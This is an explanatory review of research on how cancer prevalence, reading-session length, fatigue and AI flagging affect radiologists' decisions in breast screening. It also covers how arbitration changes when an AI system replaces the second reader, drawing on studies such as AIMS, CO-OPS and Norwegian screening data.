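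Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) tested whether experts at work behave in the same way by adding 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the routine screening work of a large academic hospital. Over nine months, each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who read it among their ordinary cases. The additions raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

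The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. They wanted to recall 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the session, though this difference could be due to chance. In the session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. A change of threshold alone cannot explain this difference. Either the radiologists also noticed less in the clinic, or the difference is noise from a sample of only 50 cancers.

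*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish reader study, used an equally enriched sample of 758 mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The researchers compared the original screening decisions with new double readings and consensus discussions, first without AI and six weeks later with it.

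| | Flagged by either reader | Sensitivity after consensus | Specificity after consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 34% | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched set, without AI | 59% | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched set, with AI | 46% | 75% | 86% |

Nobody had told the study radiologists what share of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised it was high and unconsciously lowered their thresholds. The AI then moved those thresholds part of the way back up. Its operating point came from ordinary screening, and on its own it flagged 36% of the set, close to the original readers' 34%. By the threshold rule, that setting was far too strict for a set in which half the women had cancer. A reviewer who follows an AI calibrated for the whole population may therefore recall too few women from a queue where cancer is common.

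However, a lower threshold cannot explain all of the change. The original decisions correspond to a d′ of about 2.4. At that level of skill, readers who found 81% of the cancers would be expected to recall about 6% of the healthy women, but the study radiologists recalled 33%. They were different people from the original readers, and they lacked earlier mammograms, biopsy histories and any symptoms the women had reported. Their decisions did not affect patients. The study shows how much readers' results can change in an enriched set, but it does not isolate the effect of prevalence.

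### Prompts create base rates of their own

Kunar tested computer prompts on sets of images in which cancer was rare. In each of two experiments, 20 people with no training in reading mammograms judged 1,000 images in each condition. Kunar had pasted a cancer into 100 of these images. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of the 100, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent in the other 20. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 normal images.

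The participants missed the fewest cancers when a box marked them correctly and, in the first experiment, the most when there was no box. Kunar attributes such errors to over-reliance on the prompts, but the base rates partly justify that reliance. By these counts, 26% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 3% of those without. It made sense to require stronger evidence before reporting a cancer in an image without a box, although this made participants more likely to miss the 20 unmarked cancers.

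The timing of the prompts affected both missed cancers and false alarms. In the first experiment, participants who saw the boxes from the start missed 26% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of the normal images. When they could choose to see the boxes after making their own judgement, they did so for 34% of images, missed 32% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 17% of the normal images. In the second experiment, the boxes always appeared after a first judgement, and participants missed fewer cancers than when the boxes were there from the start, without raising more false alarms. These results favour letting reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's marks, although the images contained copies of only four tumours and the participants were not radiologists.

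### Quitting early and asking for more evidence

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the low prevalence effect with a multiple-decision model. In this model, a person searching an image attends to one item after another and decides whether each looks enough like the target. A separate quitting threshold sets how long they search before answering that no target is present. When targets are rare, people require more evidence to call an item a target and give up sooner. In the experiments, the decision threshold and the time taken to answer "absent" both changed with prevalence, while sensitivity (d′) and the time taken to find a target did not.

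Eye-tracking supports the claim that people quit searching sooner when targets are rare. Kunar cites work by Rich and colleagues in which people made fewer eye movements under these conditions and more often failed to look at the target at all. Expectation alone can have a similar effect on experts. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, after being told to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. The average time they spent on each normal image rose from 8–10 seconds at the lowest expectation to 17–18 seconds at the highest.

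But searching for longer does not necessarily mean finding more. *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues) reports that in eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays, radiologists who expected more disease spent more time on the images but were no more accurate. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes an attempt to slow volunteers down with "speeding tickets" for hasty answers. They took longer but missed just as many targets. They may have decided at the usual moment and then waited before answering.

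For a final reviewer, the model's stricter decision threshold probably matters more than its early end to searching. If the AI has drawn a box around the suspicious area, the reviewer has little searching to do and is unlikely to quit before looking at it. The reviewer still has to decide how suspicious the area must be, and prevalence influences that judgement. A first reader working without marks may both stop searching too soon and apply a stricter threshold.

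If the problem is a strict threshold, making targets more common should help, and it does, but it also increases false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this by adding fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants detected more targets, but in the second experiment false alarms almost tripled and d′ did not improve. Peltier and Becker report the same trade-off when researchers interspersed blocks of rare targets with blocks of common ones and gave feedback on the common ones. An AI that enriches the reviewer's queue also raises prevalence, without fake targets. On this evidence, it should make the reviewer more willing to recall women, but no better at telling which flagged women have cancer.

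People also differ in how much they adjust. *Individual differences in shifting decision criterion* tested the recognition memory of 95 people while changing the share of test items they had seen before. Some people shifted their thresholds appropriately, others did not shift them at all, and each person was consistent in how much they shifted. If reviewers vary as much, a centre cannot use averages to predict how a particular arbiter will respond to a new queue.

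### Are there other explanations?

One rival explanation is that people see the rare targets but press the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 volunteers to find tools among toys, birds and other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Volunteers without that option missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. Volunteers with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining effect of prevalence was not statistically significant.

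With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Kunar lists several later studies that removed such slips and still found more misses when targets were rare. Hasty key presses are also an unlikely cause of the clinic's 30% miss rate, since the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study used their normal reporting procedure. Fleck and Mitroff thought their result did not apply to radiology, where readers spend much longer on each image. They expected misses there to have other causes, and pointed to a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

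That study is less of a contradiction than it appears, because Gur and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A reader can become much stricter without changing how they rank the cases. The team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as Evans and colleagues note, which fits a change of threshold with no change in skill.

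Feedback also affects how people respond when the base rate falls. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10%. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more lenient without this feedback. Their d′ hardly changed in either case, and a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave broadly similar results.

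Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and begin to say "yes" more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and say "yes" less.

Reviewers in screening hear about false alarms sooner than missed cancers. In the illustrative second queue, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.7 who followed the threshold rule would soon hear of about 44 false alarms, but might wait years to hear of the one missed cancer. If Lyu and colleagues are right, this would make reviewers stricter, perhaps stricter than the consequences of each kind of error justify. Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers no feedback, and misses still tripled before corrections. Their volunteers searched a crowded display and could quit early, whereas Lyu and colleagues showed each dot alone.

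The hardest problem is that the laboratory differs from the clinic. In Evans and colleagues' study, the radiologists in the high-prevalence session knew that they were in an experiment and that no woman would be called back. That could have made them more willing to say "recall" whatever the prevalence. The researchers reply that motivation should if anything have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. This addresses the possibility that radiologists made less effort in the clinic, but not the effect of removing real consequences from the experiment, since a radiologist who cares about patients also has reason to avoid needless recalls.

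Evans and colleagues could not easily have separated the effect of prevalence from the effect of setting. Raising prevalence to 50% in a working clinic would have revealed the experiment, and testing at 1% prevalence in a laboratory would have required radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms. They proposed planting known cases at a later stage of assessment, where doctors already expect more disease. An AI-filtered queue would allow a similar test without changing the setting as much.

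The evidence that prevalence moves the decision threshold is strong. The effect appears in different laboratories and tasks, and Wolfe reports similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and specialists who examine cervical smears. The size of the effect on screening radiologists is much less certain. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening, but that estimate relies on comparing the clinic with the laboratory, so it would be too high if the setting explains some of the difference.

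The effect of very low prevalence in the second queue is also uncertain. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that a particular sign of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than the disease. A reviewer familiar with cancer in general may therefore have little experience of a particular sign. However, the game's players were not trained readers, and some of the rarer items may also have been harder to recognise.

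### How the queue changes over time

A reviewer who has adapted to one base rate may have to adapt again, because the share of cases an AI flags can change even if the women being screened do not. In Kelly and colleagues' study of past mammograms, the Google system flagged 6.3% of cases from an older Hologic scanner and 10.9% from a newer Hologic model. The two scanners examined different women, which may account for part of the gap. If the AI found the same 68 cancers per 10,000 women at both rates, the higher rate would lengthen the review queue from 630 cases to 1,090 and lower the share of those cases with cancer from 10.8% to 6.2%.

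The team had the same problem when they ran the system at 12 London screening sites, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had chosen the operating points using mammograms from around 2016, but the live test began in late 2023. At one of the two screening services, the AI flagged 11.3% of women and the human first readers flagged 3.8%. At the other, the AI flagged 12.3% and the first readers 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the operating points, and the AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. The human rate was then 4.7% at both, so only the first service met the researchers' aim of keeping the AI within two percentage points of the first reader.

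The AI ranked cases as well in the live test as in the older data, with an AUC of 0.98 in both, measured separately for each breast. But the old operating point no longer suited the new images. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to newer equipment, human readers who had become more specific, and differences in the mix of cases. Because they could not yet know which women would develop cancer, they had to adjust the system by its recall rate, which varied considerably from week to week. In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) recommend introducing AI in phases and calibrating it at each site.

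One AI setting is unlikely to suit every site in a national programme. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 mammography systems, most of those in the UK breast screening programme, and found differences in image-processing software, settings, radiation dose and hardware. It did not measure whether these differences changed any AI's output. The data used to develop AI can also come from older equipment than clinics now use. In the dataset described by *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, one software version on an older Hologic scanner accounted for 45.8% of all studies.

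Software upgrades can change the queue in ways that don't show up in the flagging rate. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial system, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The older version gave its top score to 10.1% of examinations and the newer one to 10.7%. Of these top-scoring cases, 5.4% were cancers found at screening with the older version and 5.5% with the newer one. A manager tracking only these figures would have seen almost no change.

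Yet the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It added 58 of these cancers to the top group and dropped 11. Among interval cancers, 23 entered the group and 24 left it. Both radiologists had scored 20 of those 24 as normal, so only an AI flag could have sent those 20 to a final reviewer. The newer version also gave the top score to 963 healthy women whom the original readers had recalled by mistake, up from 774. A reviewer might therefore find more false alarms convincing, even though the overall base rate had barely changed.

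Human readers' recall rates also drift. When the screening programme in New South Wales moved from film to digital mammography, recalls among women attending for the first time rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000, while recalls at later visits fell slightly, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. These figures are not adjusted for other changes over the period. Where AI is an additional reader, such a shift can change the final reviewer's base rate even if the software stays the same.

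## Does the reviewer's attention fade over a session?

Readers of ordinary screening mammograms get faster and stricter as a session goes on. It is less certain whether they also miss more cancers, but any increase over the first hour or two seems to be small. There appears to be no published study of how an arbiter's decisions change during a session, so the evidence comes from these readers, whose job is somewhat different.

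### From radar screens to break rules

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. Despite their training, they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Mackworth had observers watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever the hand jumped two steps instead of one. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement.

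Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in detection, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a long dispute over whether people become less able to tell signals from non-signals or start to require more evidence before reporting one; two teams published opposite answers in 1963.

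The dispute has lasted partly because volunteers in these experiments raise few false alarms. When false alarms are already close to zero, volunteers who adopt a stricter threshold miss more targets but raise barely fewer false alarms. The usual formulas can then indicate a loss of discriminability that never happened. Craig reanalysed 30 studies in 1978 and attributed much of the decline to volunteers who at first overestimated how common the targets were and then adjusted.

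Regulators set time limits on screening before research had settled whether attention fades. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport staff who screen cabin baggage should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, could trace the 20-minute limit only to an airport security expert's belief that it came from vigilance research. European breast-screening guidelines from 2006 indicated that radiologists' performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, note that such advice rested mainly on expert opinion.

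Few studies of the vigilance decrement involve people doing real work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies in the medical research database Medline, but only four from working life. Of the two that involved radar operators, one found a decrement after 30 to 45 minutes and the other found none.

### A trial of reversed reading order

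The two readers in England normally work through a batch of mammograms in the same order. If their attention fades, both will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a trial protocol by Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), proposed that the second reader start from the other end of the batch. The women one reader saw late would then be among the first the other saw, so the pair should find more cancers.

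The trial ran for a year at 46 centres and included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, only the first reader backwards, or only the second reader backwards. A reader working backwards therefore could not tell whether the other reader was doing the same.

Reversing the second reader's order made no significant difference. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues reported that the centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers worked in opposite directions and 0.87% when they worked in the same direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The rates of recall (4.14% and 4.17%) and of disagreement between readers (3.43% and 3.48%) were also almost the same.

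This result rules out a large benefit from reversing the order, but is weak evidence that attention holds steady. Suppose each reader's sensitivity fell steadily from 90% to 80% over a batch, and their misses were otherwise independent. Together they would miss 2.33% of the cancers if they worked in the same direction and 2.17% if they worked in opposite directions. With roughly 5,200 cancers in each half of the trial, reversing the order would catch about nine more, while the confidence interval includes benefits of up to about 240.

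According to NIHR, the British public body that funded the trial, individual readers recalled fewer women towards the end of a batch but found cancers at the same rate. The comparison of reading orders did not detect this change, even in the number of disagreements, which the researchers had expected to be more sensitive than the number of cancers. The batches were also short, with a median of 35 women, so the comparison could not show what happens when someone reads several batches in a row.

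### What happens over 200 cases

The 2024 analysis used the same trial's records to follow individual readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined up batches that a reader had worked through without stopping, counting any 20 minutes without a decision as a break. They then tracked how first readers' decisions changed over up to 200 women in a row. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and all 360 readers. Screening had found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 had a cancer diagnosed from symptoms within three years, so the researchers could estimate sensitivity as well as the number of cancers found.

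Neither measure changed significantly over the 200 cases, but the recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% at the 40th woman, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Readers also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman at the start to 55.1 seconds at the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between recall rates of 4.66% and 3.24% is 28,400 women.

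Recall and reading time fell during the session both in batches read in appointment order and in reversed batches. This is evidence against the explanation that recall fell only because women with early appointments had more suspicious mammograms. If that were so, recall would have risen when a reader started with the last appointment.

The decline could also arise because fast readers with low recall rates choose longer sessions, so that only they remain by the 200th case. The researchers therefore compared sessions of at least a given length and found the same decline within each group.

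Breaks partly reversed the fall in the recall rate. Readers started at about 5% of women recalled after at least eight hours away, and at about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. In both cases the rate then fell again. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had earlier found that seven readers at one English centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. On this evidence, a compulsory break would lead to more recalls without a clear gain in cancers found.

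Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret the result as a shift in the readers' decision threshold. They use the multiple-decision model from research on rare targets, which fits the shorter reading times, the lower recall rate and the lack of a corresponding change in d′. They describe the later readings as more accurate, which is true in the sense that they produced fewer false alarms for about the same number of cancers, but the readers had not become better at recognising cancer.

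A stricter threshold should make readers miss more cancers, however. In the standard bell-curve model, if a reader starts with a sensitivity of 75% and the recall rate seen at the beginning of these sessions, becoming strict enough to match the recall rate at the 200th case would lower sensitivity to about 69%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start out so willing to recall that the women they later stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer.

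The data do not rule out a loss of that size. The researchers estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra women read, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. The study therefore makes a steep decline in detection unlikely, but does not show that readers find as many cancers at the end of a very long session as at the start.

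### A small loss in Norway

Backmann and colleagues studied 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway, covering 610,104 women. They counted any score high enough to send a case to consensus as positive, so a false positive here is a case that a radiologist marked unnecessarily, whether or not the panel then recalled the woman. The table shows their estimates beside the English recall rates.

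| Position in session | England: women recalled | Norway: false positives | Norway: cancers marked, per 1,000 readings | Norway: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (10th case in Norway) | 4.66% | 5.4% | 4.0 | 88.6% |
| 40th | 3.99% | 5.1% | 4.0 | 88.0% |
| 100th | 3.69% | 4.6% | 3.8 | 86.9% |
| 200th | 3.24% | 3.9% | 3.6 | 84.8% |

At the 100th case, the radiologists marked about eight fewer healthy women per 1,000 readings than at the 10th, and missed about 0.2 more cancers. Their median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers marked, and suggested batches of about 60 to 70 cases.

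The sensitivities in the table are too high because the study did not include interval cancers, so a missed cancer counted only if the other radiologist had marked it. The decline may also be partly an artefact of how Norwegian centres organise their work. The rate of detected cancers was nearly twice as high in the first three readings of a batch as in readings after the 66th (7.2 per 1,000 against 3.8). The researchers suspected that radiographers or first readers were alerting the next radiologist to suspicious cases, and that the radiologist then read those cases first.

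Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their models, but this does not fully solve the problem. If a radiologist's coworkers pick out the obvious cancers for early reading, the cancers left for later will be harder to see, and sensitivity will fall even if the radiologist stays equally attentive. Norway had no reversed batches to test this.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries became stricter, but that the change led to more missed cancers in Norway because its readers started from a different threshold. They add that Norwegian radiologists spent less time on each case, so speeding up may have done more harm there. They acknowledge that the two populations differ in their risk of cancer and in how often they are screened.

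The false alarms don't fit the threshold explanation well. Near the start of a session, Norwegian radiologists marked 5.4% of readings as suspicious in women without cancer, which is higher than the rate at which English readers proposed recall for all women, with or without cancer. The Norwegian threshold therefore looks looser than the English one, so tightening it should lead to fewer additional missed cancers. The two papers' findings may also differ less than their conclusions suggest. Norway's estimates imply a 10% fall in cancers marked between the 10th and 200th cases, which is well within the range that the English data allow.

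### Would an arbiter change in the same way?

An arbiter is usually at least as expert as the English first readers and, like them, can usually take as long as a case needs. The mammogram also stays on the screen, unlike a blip on a wartime radar set. But the first readers worked through unfiltered batches and knew that a colleague would read the same images. Nearly every case in an arbiter's queue has already been found suspicious by a reader or the AI, and no further reader will check the arbiter's decision.

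Few arbiters would review close to 200 cases in a row unless one person served several centres. The average English centre screens about 25,000 women a year, according to the trial's protocol. At the disagreement rate seen in CO-OPS, its arbiters would receive about 17 disputed cases a week. An additional AI reader that flagged cases at the rate in the earlier illustration would send them about 42 a week. Those would take about an hour at one to two minutes each, the pace of ordinary arbitration in Aberdeen.

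An arbiter's threshold for recall could shift even over a short queue, because recall in the English data fell fastest over the first 40 cases. English readers were also most inclined to recall after a long break, and an arbiter who holds one session a week starts every session after one. If arbiters behave in the same way, a woman's chance of recall will depend slightly on whether her case comes up first or last.

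Arbiters may not behave the same way as readers, because their cases are different. If readers become stricter as they notice how rarely cancer turns up, arbiters should do so less in a queue where 7% of women have cancer than in one where 0.5% do. If readers become stricter to save effort as the session goes on, arbiters might do so in both queues. One reason to favour the second explanation is that English readers see at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and hardly need to relearn after each break that cancer is rare.

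Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, predicted that if an AI system removed the straightforward normal cases, the remaining cases would be harder and so more tiring, but cancer would be more common among them, which should raise sensitivity. They also warned that false prompts could interrupt a reading session and lead to more false alarms.

An AI flag can change how long a radiologist spends on a case. In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on cases the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified cases and 99 seconds on those that triggered an alert. But those alerts were uncommon and appeared among ordinary readings. An arbiter who sees only flagged cases may not slow down as much.

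Airport studies suggest that a heavy workload could matter more than session length. Buser and colleagues let 22 baggage screeners work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. To test the screeners, the airport's system inserted images of forbidden items into real X-rays. Over the four months of the study, the detection rate of screeners with longer sessions fell as a session went on only when they had to inspect many images per minute. In an earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues describe, screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of the test items at first but 87% after half an hour.

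A simulation in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) also supported more flexible breaks. Arbiters work far more slowly than baggage screeners, but a centre could put them under similar pressure by giving them a fixed hour to clear a growing queue.

The effect of deciding last is harder to predict. An arbiter who knows that nobody will catch a mistake might stay alert, or might recall the woman whenever there is doubt. Some arbiters also work in pairs, as in the study by Warren and colleagues, and one may notice when the other's attention slips. None of the studies of long reading sessions tested these possibilities.

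Researchers could probably measure changes during arbitration without a new trial. England's screening software records arbitration decisions, and the version adapted for CO-OPS also recorded the time of each reader's decision. The trial produced 41,264 disagreements. If the times of the arbitration decisions still exist, researchers could use them to check whether the recall rate falls during a session. The result would be hard to interpret unless arbiters took the cases in an arbitrary order.

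### Tiredness and habitual dismissal

A tired reviewer may still find cancers, and dismissing flags may come from habit rather than tiredness, though people often call all of these problems "fatigue". In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) measured tiredness and accuracy separately. They asked 45 NHS readers to examine 40 cases in a session of nearly two hours, using digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers. Readers at some hospitals had a break every 40 minutes, while most of those at the others had none.

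Readers without a break reported more fatigue afterwards (44% against 33% on a self-rated scale), and their blinks became longer. Yet both groups classified 87% of cases correctly. In the group without a break, median sensitivity fell from 100% in the first 20 cases to 90% in the last 20, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). With only 19 cancers in the set, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

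Tiredness from a long shift may harm performance more than an hour or two of reading does. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study in which trainee radiologists made major errors in 2% of reports during the last two hours of long shifts, compared with 1% earlier. They also report that CO-OPS readers were slightly more likely to recall women in the evening, with no clear change in cancer detection. Within a session, recall falls instead, so tiredness alone does not explain the lower recall at the end of a batch. For a centre that schedules arbitration after a full day's clinic, the clinic may be a bigger concern than the length of the arbitration session.

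Habitual dismissal has a different cause. Hospital staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day can come to assume that the next one is false. This is usually called alarm fatigue, although the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found no agreed definition. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites an estimate that 10–20% of clinical alarms require action. In the illustrative queue from an additional AI reader, four of 865 flags (0.5%) would be cancers.

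A strict threshold makes sense in such a queue, but a reviewer who dismisses a flag because the previous hundred were false is no longer weighing the evidence. The comparison with hospital alarms is imperfect because a nurse can ignore or silence an alarm, while a reviewer has to open each case and record a decision, though they can do so after barely looking.

A night's sleep should help a tired reviewer, but it would not restore trust in a system that is nearly always wrong. A centre could therefore look for habitual dismissal by tracking reviewers' recall rates and reading times over months, while checking that the AI's operating point and the mix of cases had stayed the same.

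## What happens to arbitration when AI replaces the second reader?

When AI replaces the second reader, arbiters receive more cases and dismiss most of the extra cancers that the AI has flagged. This is the main result of AIMS, the British study in which pairs of readers arbitrated thousands of past cases. Arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together flagged 17% more women with cancer than two human readers did. After arbitration, the difference fell to under 3%. Earlier studies could not have shown this because they simulated the arbiters.

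### Why simulations fall short

Most studies of AI as a second reader use old screening records. Researchers run the software on stored mammograms and pair its output with the first reader's recorded decision. If the two disagree, the case would need arbitration, but often the records contain no arbitration decision because both original readers had cleared the woman. The researchers must then use another old decision or an assumption in its place.

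In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) simulated replacing the second reader with Mia, the system later tested in Aberdeen. Across 275,900 screening cases from England and Hungary, they found that arbitration would have risen from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%. When Mia and the first reader disagreed, the researchers used the original arbiter's decision if there was one, and otherwise the second reader's. In cases that had not gone to arbitration, the second reader had agreed with the first, so the researchers counted a woman as cleared if both readers had cleared her, even when Mia flagged her.

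Mia flagged 111 of the 373 known interval cancers, but only 27 of the 111 led to a recall in the simulation. Under the researchers' rule, a woman could be recalled only if at least one person had originally wanted to recall her, so this result does not show that arbiters would have dismissed the other 84. The simulation could still lose cancers that only the second reader had spotted. At the English sites, sensitivity was slightly lower with AI (83.9%) than without it (86.1%). Sharma and colleagues regard their detection figures as a lower bound and call for prospective studies of how arbiters respond to AI output.

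Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria simulated the arbiter instead. Their simulated third reader recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer and 43.7% of those without, matching the past rates of real third readers. Across 149,105 screenings, replacing one of the first two readers with AI found 33 more cancers and avoided 354 needless recalls, but increased arbitrations by 11.6%. The researchers then varied how often the third reader deferred to the AI after disagreeing with it. When the reader deferred regardless of whether the AI was right, sensitivity fell below that of the existing system once the reader was deferring in about 30% of disagreements.

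The 97.5% figure is the simulation's weak point. Real third readers achieved it on cases that another person had already found suspicious, but the simulation also applied it to cancers that only the AI had flagged. The researchers also considered only arbiters who moved towards the AI's assessment, not those who dismissed its flags more readily than a colleague's.

In *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell used 108,970 screenings in Western Australia to estimate how good arbiters would need to be. A radiologist and the AI disagreed on 20,120 of these, and nobody had arbitrated the disagreements. The researchers simulated arbitration by giving these cases varying probabilities of recall. To be more than 95% sure of improving on the programme's cancer detection rate, arbiters would have to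 recall at least 63% of the interval cancers in disputed cases, even if they recalled every cancer that the original screening had found. If they recalled only 80% of the cancers found by the original screening, they would need to recall 91% of the interval cancers.

Kelly and colleagues also had to work without arbiters in the companion study to AIMS. They tested the Google system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five English screening services. The AI identified 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human readers, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers estimated that using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the arbitration rule. But this estimate treats every cancer sent to arbitration as detected, because they could count only the cancers that would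 reach arbitration or the assessment clinic.

### Putting real arbiters into the experiment

Warren and colleagues selected 25,000 women from each of two London centres, most of them screened in 2016. After exclusions, they analysed 45,602 women, each of whom counted in both arms. In the human arm, the original decisions of the first and second readers determined whether a woman's case went to arbitration. In the AI arm, the Google system's decision replaced the second reader's.

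Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. They worked in changing pairs outside normal hours, on batches of ten cases that mixed the two arms. Only one had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 example cases that showed the AI's decision and the true outcome.

None of these decisions affected a patient, which may have changed how the arbiters behaved. But Warren and colleagues also had the human arm arbitrated again, instead of reusing the original decisions, so the artificial setting applied to both arms.

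Google built the AI system, trained the readers to use it and chose its operating points using 10,000 other cases from each centre. Google employees also co-wrote both AIMS papers. The NIHR funded the research. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly with other equipment, because about 94% of the women in the arbitration study had their mammograms on Hologic machines, which make up only about half of those in the NHS programme.

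| After arbitration | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations at centre 1 (disagreements only) | 891 | 2,158 |
| Arbitrations at centre 2 (every proposed recall) | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2 percentage points). Warren and colleagues had decided in advance to call the AI arm "noninferior" if they could rule out a loss of five points in sensitivity or specificity. This is a very loose test for specificity, since a five-point loss would have more than doubled the number of healthy women recalled. But the AI arm passed comfortably and recalled slightly fewer healthy women than the human arm.

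Sensitivity looks low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The original screening found 352 of these 723 cancers, so repeating its decisions exactly would give a sensitivity of 48.7%. The other 371 were interval or next-round cancers, some of which no reader could have caught. According to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, Norwegian reviews by readers who knew the outcome classified only 20–30% of screen-detected and interval cancers as missed.

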